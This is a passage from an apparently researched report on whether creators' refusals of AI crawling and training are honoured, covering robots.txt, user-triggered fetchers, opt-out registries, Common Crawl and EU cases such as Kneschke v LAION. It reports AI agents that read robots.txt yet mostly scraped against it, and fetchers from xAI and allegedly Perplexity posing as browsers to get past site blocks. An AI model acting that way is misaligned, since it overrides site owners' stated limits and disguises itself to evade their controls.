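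OpenAI and Perplexity, an AI search company, argue that robots.txt need not apply when a person asked for the page. Google's documentation gives the same reason for its user-triggered fetchers. People who open a page in a browser do not check robots.txt either, and a reader who asks a chatbot to summarize one long story seems to be doing something similar. Anthropic makes no such exception, so the same line in an artist's robots.txt file has a different effect depending on which chatbot the reader uses.

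Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI store the pages they fetch and use the copies to answer other people's questions for between about 30 minutes and a day or more. This makes the service closer to a small search index than to a browser. If a writer corrects or deletes a story, chatbots may still describe the old version the next day.

User-triggered visits can also strain a small site, the problem Martijn Koster designed robots.txt to solve. An overloaded server can return a time to wait before trying again. None of the services that Chen and colleagues tested followed this instruction, and xAI sent five to seven requests at once when the server reported an error. Per-visitor speed limits, such as AO3's, do little against a fetcher that spreads its requests over thousands of addresses.

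### AI agents that scrape on request

People like the ones who scraped Cara and AO3 can now ask an AI agent to write and run the scraper. *ScrapeBench* (2026) tested whether six agents followed a website's rules when asked to scrape it. All six retrieved robots.txt at least 60 percent of the time, and the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok agents almost always did. Looking up the rules did not make them more likely to comply. The GPT agent opened robots.txt every time and the terms of service 82.8 percent of the time, but its compliance rate was 14.2 percent.

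The result matters for fan archives because an agent does whatever job it is given, and its user may never have heard of robots.txt. If agents obeyed the file by default, they would prevent much careless scraping. Someone determined to copy an archive could still write a scraping script without an agent, as nyuuzyou did with AO3.

### Tracing an answer back to a scraper

Seiden and colleagues worked back from chatbots' answers to the programs that had collected the text. They used 20 test websites, including one for a fictional surrealist painter and another for an energy drink. Each site's text had ten blanks, which the server filled with different invented details for each new visitor. Returning visitors saw the same details again.

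After two months the team asked 22 chatbots about the sites, using questions that did not contain the details. ChatGPT said the painter had grown up in Larrymouth. The server had generated the name Larrymouth for only one visitor, so the team could look up which program had received that version of the page.

A chatbot might produce an invented detail by chance. The team drew each detail from at least 1,000 possibilities and required two matches before linking a scraper to a chatbot, so the chance of an accidental link is roughly one in a million. They also discarded doubtful matches, such as bare numbers that a chatbot could have produced for other reasons. This removed 928 of the 2,325 matches in the first round.

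Eighteen of the 22 chatbots returned details from the sites. Six (ERNIE, Grok, Kimi, Qwen, Reka and Solar) repeated text that the server had given to programs posing as ordinary browsers. Kimi, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, appeared to rotate through a long list of browser names. Ten chatbots repeated text that the server had sent to a search engine's crawler. Some of these arrangements are publicly known, such as Claude's use of Brave. Others are undocumented, including those that led Perplexity, Qwen and Grok to repeat text sent to Googlebot. The Googlebot visits came from Google's own network, so the chatbots had presumably taken the text from Google's search results. An artist who refuses every AI company by name but stays in Google Search may therefore still appear in chatbots' answers.

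In the next stage, the team took ten sites offline and put a robots.txt file that refused all bots on the other ten. Twelve of the 18 chatbots kept repeating details from both groups for at least part of the following two weeks. Only Duck.ai, from the search company DuckDuckGo, stopped in both cases. The other companies may not have broken the rule, because they or a search engine had already copied the pages before the refusal, and robots.txt has no instruction for deleting copies. Seiden and colleagues saw slightly more scraper identities behind answers about refused sites than behind answers about offline ones. This could mean that some programs visited despite the refusal, but they caution that other causes are possible. They did not test sites that had refused bots from their first day online.

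The experiment also tested retrieval rather than training. The chatbots looked up the sites while answering, and a two-month-old page has had little time to enter a model's training data. Seiden and colleagues suggest running the same method for longer to look for training. An illustrator cannot use this study to learn whether a company trained on their portfolio.

### Figures from companies that sell protection

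Companies that manage web traffic see many more sites than the handful used in academic tests. TollBit monitors bots and sells publishers a way to charge for access, so it gains customers when site owners lose faith in robots.txt. According to PPC Land, TollBit's report for the first half of 2026 found that about 15 percent of the AI page fetchers it identified on European sites reached pages those sites had closed to them. ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and You.com's YouBot each did so on nearly half of the European sites that named them. Bytespider also ignored Liu and colleagues' refusal, so two very different methods produced similar evidence about it.

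TollBit counts every request for a disallowed page as a bypass, even if the operator never promised to comply. The count also depends on which bots site owners have named in robots.txt. Only 9 percent of European sites disallow Claude-User, compared with 26 percent in North America, and a fetcher that few sites disallow has few chances to break a rule. PPC Land likewise says a low count may reflect a bot's obscurity rather than its compliance.

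An earlier edition, TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025), reported that 13.26 percent of AI bots' requests bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, about four times the earlier share. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 2026 one, which measures fetchers rather than requests. Some of the fourfold rise could come from site owners blocking more bots in robots.txt, since the same request counts as a bypass once a site has added a rule against it.

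### Disguised crawlers and borrowed names

A program is identified by its User-Agent header, a line of text sent with each request, but its operator can write anything there. Liu and colleagues found that seven of nine crawlers obeyed robots.txt, but this covers only crawlers that used their real names. A scraper labeled as Chrome would have looked like a human visitor in their logs, so the finding cannot show how many others used false names. Operators who plan to ignore robots.txt have the most reason to hide, so any count of named crawlers probably overstates compliance.

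Chen and colleagues could identify xAI's disguised visits because they had prompted each one themselves. No one can prompt a training crawler this way, because it visits sites on its own schedule. The evidence about disguise therefore comes almost entirely from programs that answer users, and nobody knows how much training data disguised crawlers collect.

The best-known dispute over disguised crawlers is between Cloudflare and Perplexity. In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity of using undeclared crawlers that posed as an ordinary Chrome browser after sites had blocked its declared ones. Cloudflare had registered new domains, told nobody about them and barred all bots from them, yet Perplexity could still answer detailed questions about their contents. Cloudflare then removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots.

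Perplexity dismissed the accusation as marketing. It replied that its assistant fetches a page only when a user asks for it, which it considers different from crawling. It also said Cloudflare had confused its traffic with that of BrowserBase, a cloud browser service that Perplexity used only occasionally.

If Perplexity is right about BrowserBase, Cloudflare overestimated the amount of disguised traffic, but that alone would not explain Perplexity's answers about the test sites. The argument that a fetcher acts for users is a reason to disregard robots.txt, but it does not obviously justify changing the fetcher's name to get around a server's block. Cloudflare sells crawler blocking, so it stood to gain from a post that made blocking look necessary.

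Seiden and colleagues cite Perplexity as an example of a prominent AI company using false names, but their own results do not settle whether it does. In spring 2026, Perplexity's answers contained only details that the server had shown to PerplexityBot and Googlebot, and none that it had shown to visitors that identified themselves as browsers. However, their server never refused PerplexityBot's requests, which is when Cloudflare says the disguise appeared. The evidence against xAI is stronger, because Seiden and colleagues and Chen and colleagues independently found its fetcher posing as a browser.

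Scrapers that use another crawler's name can also make a company that obeys robots.txt appear to ignore it. A scraper may call itself GPTBot or Googlebot because some sites welcome those crawlers. If it then opens pages that robots.txt closes to GPTBot, the site's log may show GPTBot as the visitor. In the experiment with three versions of robots.txt, some apparent violations by otherwise compliant bots came from such impostors.

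Site owners can check a crawler's name against the network address its request came from, if the company publishes its addresses. When Liu and colleagues ran their tests, OpenAI, Apple, Amazon and Common Crawl published theirs, but Anthropic and ByteDance did not. For those two, the team searched the web for reports linking the same addresses to the same crawler. The identification of Bytespider was therefore less certain than that of GPTBot, although TollBit's figures support it. Cloudflare has proposed a more reliable method, Web Bot Auth, in which a crawler signs its requests cryptographically. Signing would let honest operators prove who they are, but an unsigned request could still come from anyone.

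### Active blocking

With active blocking, a server or a service in front of it, such as Cloudflare, checks a visitor's name, network address and sometimes finer details of how its software behaves. Unwanted visitors get an error, a CAPTCHA or a page of fake content. Bytespider could ignore a refusal in robots.txt, but it cannot copy a picture that the server does not send. According to PPC Land, Cloudflare has also offered a tool since December 2024 that converts a site's robots.txt rules into firewall rules, so owners can enforce refusals they have already written.

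To find out how many popular sites block AI crawlers, Liu and colleagues first visited the 10,000 most popular sites with an automated browser that identified itself as Chrome. They set aside the 1,487 sites that turned it away, since those might have refused any automated visitor. They then visited the rest as ClaudeBot and as anthropic-ai, another name associated with Anthropic. They counted a site as blocking if it returned an error or a page of very different length from the one Chrome had received. This method produced the figure of at least 14 percent given earlier. The true share is probably higher, because the method misses sites that check only network addresses and sites that refuse every automated visit.

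The team also tested Cloudflare's one-click block on a website of its own, sending requests under the names of AI crawlers and 590 other programs with the block off and then on. The block stopped 17 AI crawlers. Cloudflare had not published the list of crawlers it blocked, so customers could not know which ones still got through. In October 2024, the block was on at 107 (5.7 percent) of the 1,875 popular Cloudflare sites whose setting the team could determine.

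A block works only against visitors that the server can recognize. xAI's fetcher does not identify itself by name, so a rule against that name would not stop it. Blocking data center addresses would also miss most of its visits, since only 38 of the 100 requests that Chen and colleagues checked at random came from hosting companies. An illustrator who wants to stop such visitors needs software that analyzes their behavior, which in practice means relying on a service like Cloudflare to judge which visitors are bots. Stricter checks are also more likely to inconvenience human readers and the fans who save stories to the Wayback Machine.

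Blocking cannot separate search from training when one crawler collects pages for both. The server can decide whether to send a page, but it can't control how the copy is used. A comic artist who blocks Googlebot to prevent training also disappears from Google Search. An artist who stays in search can only ask Google not to train on their work, through the Google-Extended line in robots.txt. Artists face the same choice with Apple's Applebot. Liu and colleagues found a similar overlap at Meta, which used the same two crawler names to collect training data and to open pages at a user's request.

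Cloudflare wants AI companies to solve this by running separate crawlers for search, for training and for agents that act on a user's behalf. Until they do, its September 2026 rule lets a dual-purpose crawler keep its access only if it honors training refusals, which gives even Google a commercial reason to comply. Artists must still trust the company's statement about what it does with its copy of their work.

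Sites that refuse AI crawlers but stay in search can also lose readers. News publishers that refused AI crawlers in robots.txt lost about 7 percent of their weekly traffic within six weeks, according to research from Rutgers and Wharton cited by PPC Land. The effect on a personal portfolio or a fan archive may be quite different. An owner who accepts the loss may still find the work in chatbots' answers if it remains in Google's search results.

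## Do registries, company forms and training sets honor refusals?

When an illustrator refuses a crawler in robots.txt, the server's log shows whether the crawler stayed away. The log can't show whether a refusal sent to a registry or an AI company was honored, because that refusal takes effect later, when someone builds a dataset or trains a model. Evidence on whether these refusals are honored comes from the companies' own statements, publishers who looked for their pages in old archives, and researchers who examined public datasets.

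### Have I Been Trained

Spawning runs the best-known do-not-train registry, which began with a website called Have I Been Trained. The site let people search LAION-5B, the dataset used to train Stable Diffusion, and see the pictures it linked to.

An illustrator who found a drawing there could mark it as refused, and Spawning would add the drawing's web address to the registry. Illustrators could also opt out a whole web domain or add pictures through a browser extension. In early 2023, Spawning reviewed each claim by hand, according to The Decoder's *Artists remove 80 million images from Stable Diffusion 3 training data*.

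A registry listing has no effect until a developer checks it. Spawning offers developers a standalone tool, Data Diligence, that runs while they download pictures from a dataset's list of addresses. It checks the addresses against the registry in large batches and recognizes several other machine-readable refusals. An artist can therefore refuse after the dataset is built and still keep the picture out of the next model. Spawning argues that reopening the robots.txt file behind each of a billion links would take developers far more time and computing than checking the registry.

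The registry cannot recognize copies of a picture, so each repost of a drawing needs its own entry, and Spawning concedes that there is no effective way to refuse every copy at once. The registry also works better for pictures than for stories. Spawning's software checks the registry when a developer downloads training data, but a developer can train a language model on pages a crawler has already stored and skip that download.

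### Eighty million refusals

In December 2022 Spawning announced that Stability AI would take the registry into account when training Stable Diffusion 3. Artists had until March 3, 2023 to list their work. A few days later, Spawning reported about 80 million refused images, around 3 percent of the more than two billion LAION images that Stable Diffusion used.

Open Future's *Spawning.ai announces to have collected opt-out requests for 80 million artworks* (2023) reports that people had looked up and opted out only a little over 40,000 of those works individually through Have I Been Trained, or about one in 2,000. The other 79 million or more came through platforms such as ArtStation and large rightholders such as Shutterstock, which sells stock photographs.

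The Decoder reports that the partner platforms either let artists opt out or excluded their images by default. The total combines the two, so it does not show how many artists chose to opt out. This arrangement is an early case of delegated consent, a pattern Lawenda later found in Czech and Slovak web shops.

The small number of individual entries does not show that few artists objected. Artists had about three months to hear of the site, and the tools for refusing many images at once were not ready in time. Some also saw no reason to register with another company, and give it more data, to get their work out of a dataset they had never agreed to join.

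### Did Stability AI remove the images?

Spawning's *In the EU, Opt-outs Are the Way Forward* reports that Stability AI removed the listed images from the training data of Stable Diffusion 3 and Stable Cascade. If so, a commercial developer excluded tens of millions of images at the request of their makers or platforms, when few others offered anything similar.

Spawning was Stability AI's partner in the project and had good reason to present it as a success, and its post cites no outside audit. To check the removals, an outsider would need the list of images used for each model to compare with the registry. Even an accurate removal would have covered only listed addresses, so a refused drawing could have remained in the data at another address. Users can also bring back a style that the developer left out, and The Decoder points to ControlNet, a method that makes it easier for people to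 adapt Stable Diffusion with their own images.

It is unclear how well the registry still works. An unsigned catalogue entry, *Spawning Do Not Train Registry*, dates the latest update to September 2025, describes the public site as "under maintenance" and calls the registry's state transitional. Artists who listed their work in 2023 depend on Spawning to keep the list available and on developers to consult it.

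### Common Crawl's list

In September 2025 Common Crawl began publishing an Opt-Out Registry, a list of sites whose owners have sent it legal requests to opt out. Common Crawl (2025) explained that many people who used its data did not know about these requests. A fan archive that had relied on robots.txt alone would not appear on the list.

Common Crawl stops collecting pages from the listed sites, but their older pages stay in the archive's files. Anyone who builds a dataset from old crawls could use the list to leave those sites out, but it is doubtful that many people do. In its *Letter to Common Crawl* (2026), the News Media Alliance, a trade association, complains that the link to the registry is one of 27 at the bottom of the home page, and that nothing there tells users to avoid the listed sites' content. Common Crawl has since marked its announcement as obsolete without giving a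 reason, although publishers were still joining the list in 2026.

Whether Common Crawl deleted old pages when publishers asked is harder to establish. PPC Land's *Common Crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims* summarizes an investigation by Alex Reisner of *The Atlantic*. *The New York Times* asked for removal in July 2023, and that November a spokesperson said Common Crawl had complied. Reisner later found many *Times* articles still in the archive. In December 2024, Common Crawl's attorney told the Danish Rights Alliance, which represents Danish rights holders, that "approximately 50% of this content has been removed." Other publishers received figures of 50, then 70, then 80 percent.

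These figures are hard to reconcile with the archive. File logs show no change to the content files since 2016, and Common Crawl's director, Rich Skrenta, told Reisner that the format is "meant to be immutable." Skrenta did not explain the percentages, which may have counted addresses that Common Crawl had hidden from its search tools. A publisher that searched those tools for its own site and found nothing could easily have concluded that the pages were gone. Skrenta has answered that the tools are for searching and were never meant to confirm removals.

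The News Media Alliance complained in April 2026 that some of its members had been waiting more than two and a half years for removals. *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that another trade body, Digital Content Next, sent a cease and desist letter in June. Its lawyers wrote that Common Crawl had sometimes confirmed a removal, then said much later that the cost of solving technical problems had prevented it. Both groups are building a legal case, so their accounts are one-sided, but they agree with Skrenta that the old files are unchanged.

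The list mostly serves organizations with lawyers. The Alliance's entry alone covers more than 900 news websites. The Alliance's letter also covers some work by volunteers, including the wikis about shows and games that fans write on fandom.com, which Fandom, Inc. asked to add. The letter also names Allrecipes, whose owner licensed its content to OpenAI, one of the companies that used Common Crawl. Home cooks' recipes on the site may therefore be off limits to Common Crawl but available to OpenAI for a fee.

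Stefan Baack, who studied Common Crawl's archive for Mozilla, suggested that it require users to attribute the content they take from it. Common Crawl has declined this too. Skrenta told Reisner that Common Crawl was "just a bunch of dusty bookshelves" and that policing attribution was not its job.

### Media Manager and the forms

In May 2024 OpenAI announced Media Manager, a more ambitious tool than either list, which would let creators claim their works and state whether OpenAI could train on them. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI is touting a new plan to protect creator works*, gives 2025 as the promised date. OpenAI said the tool would identify copyrighted text, images, audio and video. If it had worked, an illustrator could have excluded a drawing from training everywhere it appeared with a single refusal, which Spawning's registry cannot do.

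Creators criticized OpenAI's offer. One musician compared it to a burglar who, after a burglary, asks the victims for a list of items not to steal. Others wanted OpenAI to ask permission first and pay them.

OpenAI missed its date for releasing an opt-out tool. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Fails to Deliver Opt-Out System for Photographers* quotes a former employee who told TechCrunch, "To be honest, I don't remember anyone working on it." When the article appeared, OpenAI's latest comment, from August 2024, was that the tool was still in development. There is no sign that it has been released since. The delay may be partly technical, since recognizing works is hard even for YouTube and TikTok, which have spent years building systems to do it. The shared training opt-out that OpenAI backed in October 2026 covers websites and folders, so it does not replace a tool for individual works.

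In the meantime, OpenAI has offered a form, introduced with the image generator DALL-E 3, that requires photographers to submit each picture they want left out, with a detailed description. An illustrator with 600 drawings online would have to do this 600 times, then start again with the next company. People Matters, citing TechCrunch, reports that the form has no equivalent for video or audio. Ed Newton-Rex, who founded the non-profit Fairly Trained, expected Media Manager to have a similar weakness and predicted that "most creators will never even hear about it." The numbers from Have I Been Trained support that prediction.

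Spawning noted that Google and Meta had begun to collect refusals separately, and warned that nobody could keep up with a different procedure at every developer. *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, 2026) explains that most major chatbots train on consumers' conversations by default and that users have to opt out in each service. A fan writer who pastes an unpublished chapter into a chatbot to check the grammar may therefore supply it for training, even if the writer's website or fan archive has refused. Opting out in a chatbot covers only what the user types or uploads, not the stories that the company's crawler collects elsewhere.

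### Refused work in public datasets

Researchers can look for refusals in datasets that anyone can download. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025) audited CommonPool, a set of 12.8 billion image links with captions. Like LAION, CommonPool takes its links from Common Crawl, and the two datasets overlap substantially. By July 2025 people had downloaded CommonPool more than two million times.

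The team worked with the two smallest of CommonPool's four sizes, 12.8 million and 128 million pairs, and kept the pairs with English captions. They searched captions, text inside the pictures and EXIF data (details that cameras and editing programs store in an image file) for copyright notices. They also checked 955 pictures by hand for watermarks, and read the terms of service and robots.txt files of the 50 domains that supplied the most pictures. Those domains account for about 45 percent of the pairs.

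| Sign of an owner's wishes | How much the team found | Why it may not be a refusal of AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright notice in the caption, picture or EXIF data | 2.6 percent of English pairs, or about 122 million in the whole dataset | It asserts ownership and does not mention training |
| Watermark | 11 percent of the hand-checked pictures | It also asserts ownership |
| Terms of service that forbid scraping | 60 percent of pictures from the top 50 domains | The domain's owner may not be the artist |
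| robots.txt that bars GPTBot from the whole host | About a quarter of pictures from the top 50 domains | The rule may be newer than the dataset, and it names only one company's crawler |

The figures cannot be added together, and none of them is a count of works whose makers refused AI training. Only 3.2 percent of the pictures from the top domains came from services whose terms forbid both scraping and AI use outright, but the share with some sign of objection is large. The copyright notices the team found in captions, in the pictures themselves and in EXIF data hardly overlapped, so a developer who checked only one of these places would miss most of the notices in the others.

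The terms of service are the least reliable of these signs because an artist's portfolio may load its images from a server at amazonaws.com, and Amazon's terms don't show what the artist wants. Over 45 percent of the pictures from the top domains came from content delivery networks or hosting services. CommonPool, like LAION-5B, leaves out the address of the page where each picture appeared, so nobody can check that site's own rules. Lee and colleagues recommend that dataset builders publish these addresses.

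Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, yet Lee and colleagues found many pictures in the dataset on hosts that bar its crawler, CCBot. They suspect that the owners added the rule after Common Crawl had visited. CCBot may also never have visited those hosts, and instead found the links on other sites that allowed crawling. In either case, the pictures entered the dataset without Common Crawl violating robots.txt.

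The refusals do not stop later downloads either. By default, a person who downloads CommonPool's pictures to train a model does not use the name of any AI company's crawler, so rules against GPTBot or ClaudeBot do not apply. Few of the hosts block all programs.

A developer who wanted to respect watermarks would get little help from existing software. For each picture in LAION-5B, LAION published an estimated probability that it has a watermark. Lee and colleagues checked these estimates against their own labels for 1,308 of the pictures. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the estimates identified about half of the watermarked pictures, and two thirds of the pictures flagged had no watermark.

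### Cleaning old text

Some text datasets honor refusals more thoroughly. *Apertus* (2025) describes an openly documented language model whose developers started from FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two large collections built from Common Crawl. They removed every site that had blocked at least one crawler on a list of AI crawlers, including copies of the site made before the block, back to 2013. They also published how much they removed for each crawler. Rules against GPTBot were the most common, and the English collection lost more text than the multilingual one.

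A fan archive that blocked AI crawlers in 2023 would therefore also have its stories from 2015 removed, provided it had named a crawler on the list. None of the large companies described so far has promised this much. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) applies a similar filter to FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages, using the robots.txt rules in force in January 2025. The researchers then searched the filtered collection for runs of 50 words or word pieces that also appear on sites such as nytimes.com, and found fewer than before filtering. The check is useful because it also counts copies on other websites, which a rule on the original site does not cover.

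Refusals also change the makeup of training datasets. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) reports that moderate news sources have increasingly restricted AI crawlers, and that their share of Common Crawl-based training datasets has fallen relative to highly partisan sources. This shift is a disadvantage for anyone who uses models trained on this data, but it is also some evidence that blocking works, at least for datasets whose builders depend on a crawler that obeys robots.txt.

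### Why outsiders can rarely check

These audits cover datasets that their makers chose to publish. OpenAI did not disclose the data behind its image models CLIP and DALL-E, so Lee and colleagues treat CommonPool as a guide to what such data probably contains. That is reasonable for a general picture, but an artist who finds their drawing in CommonPool still can't tell whether a particular company trained on it, because the company may have used another dataset or filtered this one first.

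Without the training data, an outsider can only query the finished model, as Cui and colleagues did. Even output that closely matches a work does not show how the developer got the text. Finding no match does not show that the work was left out of training either, because a model does not repeat most of its training data.

*Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) concludes that opt-outs will be hard to enforce if developers control how they work and don't have to disclose what they train on. Developers have reasons to be reluctant to disclose, since publishing a dataset can reveal trade secrets and personal details and expose copyrighted files to further copying, as the AO3 dataset did. A company could avoid much of this by running a private version of Have I Been Trained, where artists submit a picture and learn whether the training data contains it. Artists would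 still have to trust that the company searched all of its data.

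## When does the law make an opt-out binding?

Most of the refusals described so far work only if developers choose to respect them. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, which announced the shared training opt-out, calls the effort "voluntary". Under European Union law, however, a company's right to copy a work for training can depend on whether the work's owner has refused. The United States has no such statute, and adopting one is no longer the UK government's preferred option.

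### Two EU laws

Developers copy works when they collect training data, and copying normally requires the copyright holder's permission. The EU's 2019 copyright directive makes exceptions for text and data mining, which it defines as automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information such as patterns and trends. Article 3 lets research organizations, libraries and museums mine works for scientific research, and copyright holders cannot opt out. Article 4 gives everyone else, including companies, a similar permission for works they can lawfully access. Under Article 4(3), that permission does not apply if copyright holders have "expressly reserved" the use "in an appropriate manner", such as by machine-readable means for online material.

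Lawyers call a legally binding opt-out a rights reservation. A company needs a license to copy a reserved drawing for training, and the illustrator can sue if the company doesn't have one. If the illustrator doesn't opt out, the company may copy the drawing for free.

Each member state had to write the directive into its own law, and the wordings differ. German law, for instance, recognizes a reservation for online works only if it is machine-readable. This is stricter than the directive, which gives machine-readable means as an example.

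The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, also requires companies that provide general-purpose models to have a policy to "identify and comply with" rights reservations, "including through state-of-the-art technologies" (Article 53(1)(c)). According to the Act's preamble, this duty applies to any model placed on the EU market, wherever the developer trained it. Copyright law, by contrast, generally reaches only copying within a country's borders, and many developers train in the United States. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act itself does not entitle an illustrator to compensation when a company ignores their reservation.

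### The Code of Practice

In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that providers can follow to show they comply with the Act. In its copyright chapter, signatories promise to use crawlers that obey robots.txt and to respect other machine-readable reservations that are technically workable and widely used. They also promise not to bypass paywalls and similar barriers, and to keep their crawlers off sites that courts or public authorities have found to infringe copyright persistently and on a commercial scale. These promises cover crawlers that a company runs or has others run for it, but barely cover datasets that it downloads ready-made, which is how many stories and pictures reach developers.

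By August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta refused to sign, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both still have to comply with the Act.

Signatories agree to publish information about their crawlers and how these treat robots.txt, and to name a contact for rightholders' complaints. Midjourney, which declines to name its crawlers, was not on the August 2025 list of signatories. A separate transparency chapter commits signatories to document their models, including where the data came from, but this documentation is mainly for regulators and businesses that build on the models. The public gets the summary of training content that the Act requires.

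The Code leaves open which signals count besides robots.txt. Inside Privacy's *European Commission launches consultations on the EU AI Act's copyright provisions* reports that the Commission opened a consultation on this question on December 1, 2025. The consultation drew on a study by the EU's intellectual property office of the signals rightholders already use, which Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* calls fragmented. According to the law firm CMS, the Commission will publish a list of agreed protocols and update it at least every two years. No list had appeared by October 2026, so an illustrator who relied on the noai tag could not know whether a signatory had to respect it.

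The Commission also paid for a study on whether a central registry of opt-outs is feasible. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the study found that technology that can recognize content after it has been shared, reformatted or renamed could help makers opt out effectively. Unlike Spawning's list of web addresses, a registry using that technology could cover a reposted drawing.

### Kneschke v LAION

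The main court case on what makes a reservation valid concerns a picture by the German photographer Robert Kneschke, which LAION downloaded in 2021 to check whether it matched its description. Kneschke had put the picture online through a stock photo agency. Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)* explains that the agency's terms of service and website source code contained a sentence prohibiting automated programs from scraping or downloading. Kneschke sued over the download, not over any model that someone later trained.

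The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the claim in September 2024, accepting that LAION could use the exception for scientific research, which rightsholders cannot opt out of. The judges nevertheless discussed the agency's sentence and suggested that a refusal in ordinary language might be machine-readable. The AI Act's reference to state-of-the-art technologies supports this view, since current software can read ordinary sentences. A lawyer quoted by Law360 pointed out that the judges' suggestion was not part of the judgment.

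On December 10, 2025, the Higher Regional Court in Hamburg dismissed Kneschke's appeal. It held that LAION could rely on the general exception as well as the research one, because the agency's refusal was not machine-readable, according to the law firm Freshfields. The court considered what software could do in 2021, when LAION made the copy, so the same refusal might bind a company that copies a picture today and has a language model to read it, though the ruling does not guarantee that. Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025) calls it the first substantive ruling by an EU court on machine-readable reservations in AI training, and considers the wider system "still not actionable".

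The research part of the ruling matters even more to illustrators who have validly opted out. Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V* reports that the court treated LAION, a non-commercial association that conducts AI research, as entitled to the research exception both when it created the dataset and when it published it. LAION could therefore lawfully list a picture even if the illustrator had validly reserved their rights. A company that later downloads the picture to train a commercial model makes a new copy and has to check for a reservation itself, but the dataset does not record reservations.

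Kneschke took the case to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which heard it on September 3, 2026. According to the AFP report in Unternehmen-Heute, *Datensatz für KI-Training*, the presiding judge, Thomas Koch, confirmed that the download was a reproduction, so the remaining question is whether an exception justified it. Kneschke's lawyer argued that comparing one picture with one caption is not data mining, because mining means evaluating large amounts of data. LAION's lawyer called it a model example of mining, because the comparison produces new information about whether the two match. LAION's argument seems stronger, because the directive defines mining broadly.

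Koch also said that the court would have to refer any open questions about the directive to the EU's Court of Justice. A few days later, Preiss (2026), in *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform*, described the German court as "poised" to make such a referral. According to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026), the German court will announce its decision on December 17, 2026. If it refers the case, the final judgment could be years away.

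### Whose refusal counts?

Article 4(3) refers to a reservation by the rightholders, but the agency, not Kneschke, wrote the reservation on its website. The Hamburg Regional Court saw no great difficulty in letting a photographer rely on an agency's reservation, although it did not have to decide the point. An agency sells licenses for its photographers, so it is natural to assume that it also refuses on their behalf.

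The assumption is weaker for a platform. A fan who posts on AO3 keeps the copyright and gives the site permission to display the story. On a strict reading, AO3 does not own the right to refuse mining, so it cannot reserve that right. If a shop owner in Lawenda's study never saw a default setting, it is even harder to say that the rightholder "expressly" reserved the right through it.

The strict reading, under which only the maker's own signal counts, would leave most fan writers and many illustrators with no practical way to use a right the directive gives them, because they depend on a platform's settings. A platform could remove much of the doubt by stating in its terms that users authorize it to reserve the mining rights in their work for them, and by letting them change that choice.

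A reservation in robots.txt may also bind only the crawlers it names. Hannes Snellman's *Text and data mining for AI training* contrasts the German rulings with a stricter Dutch approach. In 2024 an Amsterdam court ruled that publishers could not rely on robots.txt files that barred specific AI crawlers, because the company they were suing used none of those crawlers. On this view, a site that blocks only GPTBot, as many do, has not reserved its rights against other developers.

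### Like Company v Google

Like Company, a Hungarian company that runs news sites, brought the first case on generative AI to reach the EU's Court of Justice. It claims that Google used its articles to train Gemini and reproduced them in the chatbot's answers between June 2023 and May 2024. Its example is an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. When a user asked Gemini to summarize the article, Gemini described a 25-meter pool that the article never mentioned (Rijo, 2026, *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*).

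On November 3, 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the Court of Justice of the European Union not to answer the questions about training. The court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), summarizes his two reasons. Nobody had shown that Google trained Gemini on these articles, and Like Company relies on a right of press publishers that covers only online uses, which do not include training.

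In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) gave his view on training anyway, for completeness. He thinks the mining exception generally permits developers to train language models on protected works, but he warns that some of his views on these hypothetical questions are provisional. The opinion does not bind the court. It still matters to anyone who opts out, because if training counts as mining, a reservation can stop it. Some writers' groups would prefer the court to decide that the exception does not cover generative AI at all, since developers would then need permission even from people who had never refused.

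According to *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026), Szpunar accepts robots.txt as a normal way to reserve rights and specifically mentions Google-Extended. A refusal in a site's terms could also be enough if current crawlers can interpret it reliably. This is closer to the first Hamburg court's remarks than to the outcome of the appeal, although the appeal judges were considering 2021 software. Szpunar also thinks developers are not allowed to collect works from obvious pirate sites or bypass technical protections.

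Szpunar suggests that rightholders check whether a company respected a reservation by using the training summaries that the AI Act requires. The summaries published so far are too general for an illustrator to tell whether a company copied a particular drawing.

For chatbot answers, Szpunar distinguishes the facts in an article, which anyone may repeat, from its wording. Google could infringe the publisher's right if Gemini gets around a paywall or a block on scraping, or if its answer recognizably reuses the article's form of expression enough that readers no longer need the original. He rejects Google's argument that publishers who leave articles open to everyone implicitly license this use. The press publishers' right does not protect fan writers, but developers make the same implied-license argument about stories on open websites.

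In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, the legal scholar Thibault Schrepel (2026) counts 34 assumptions about markets in the opinion, 18 without a source. One is that publishers can bargain with Google, which he argues no competition authority has found. The criticism applies with more force to individuals, because Google may want what a news publisher withholds but would hardly notice one missing fan story.

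The judges have begun deliberating but have set no date for a judgment. Hungary's court sent its questions in April 2025, and the opinion came 19 months later.

EU law also sets limits on training that apply without a reservation. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI over song lyrics that its models had memorized and could reproduce. According to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*, the court held that the mining exception does not cover memorized text, because keeping it in the model serves no further analysis. A writer whose story a model can reproduce might have a claim even without opting out, though few fan writers are likely to be in that position.

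### The United States

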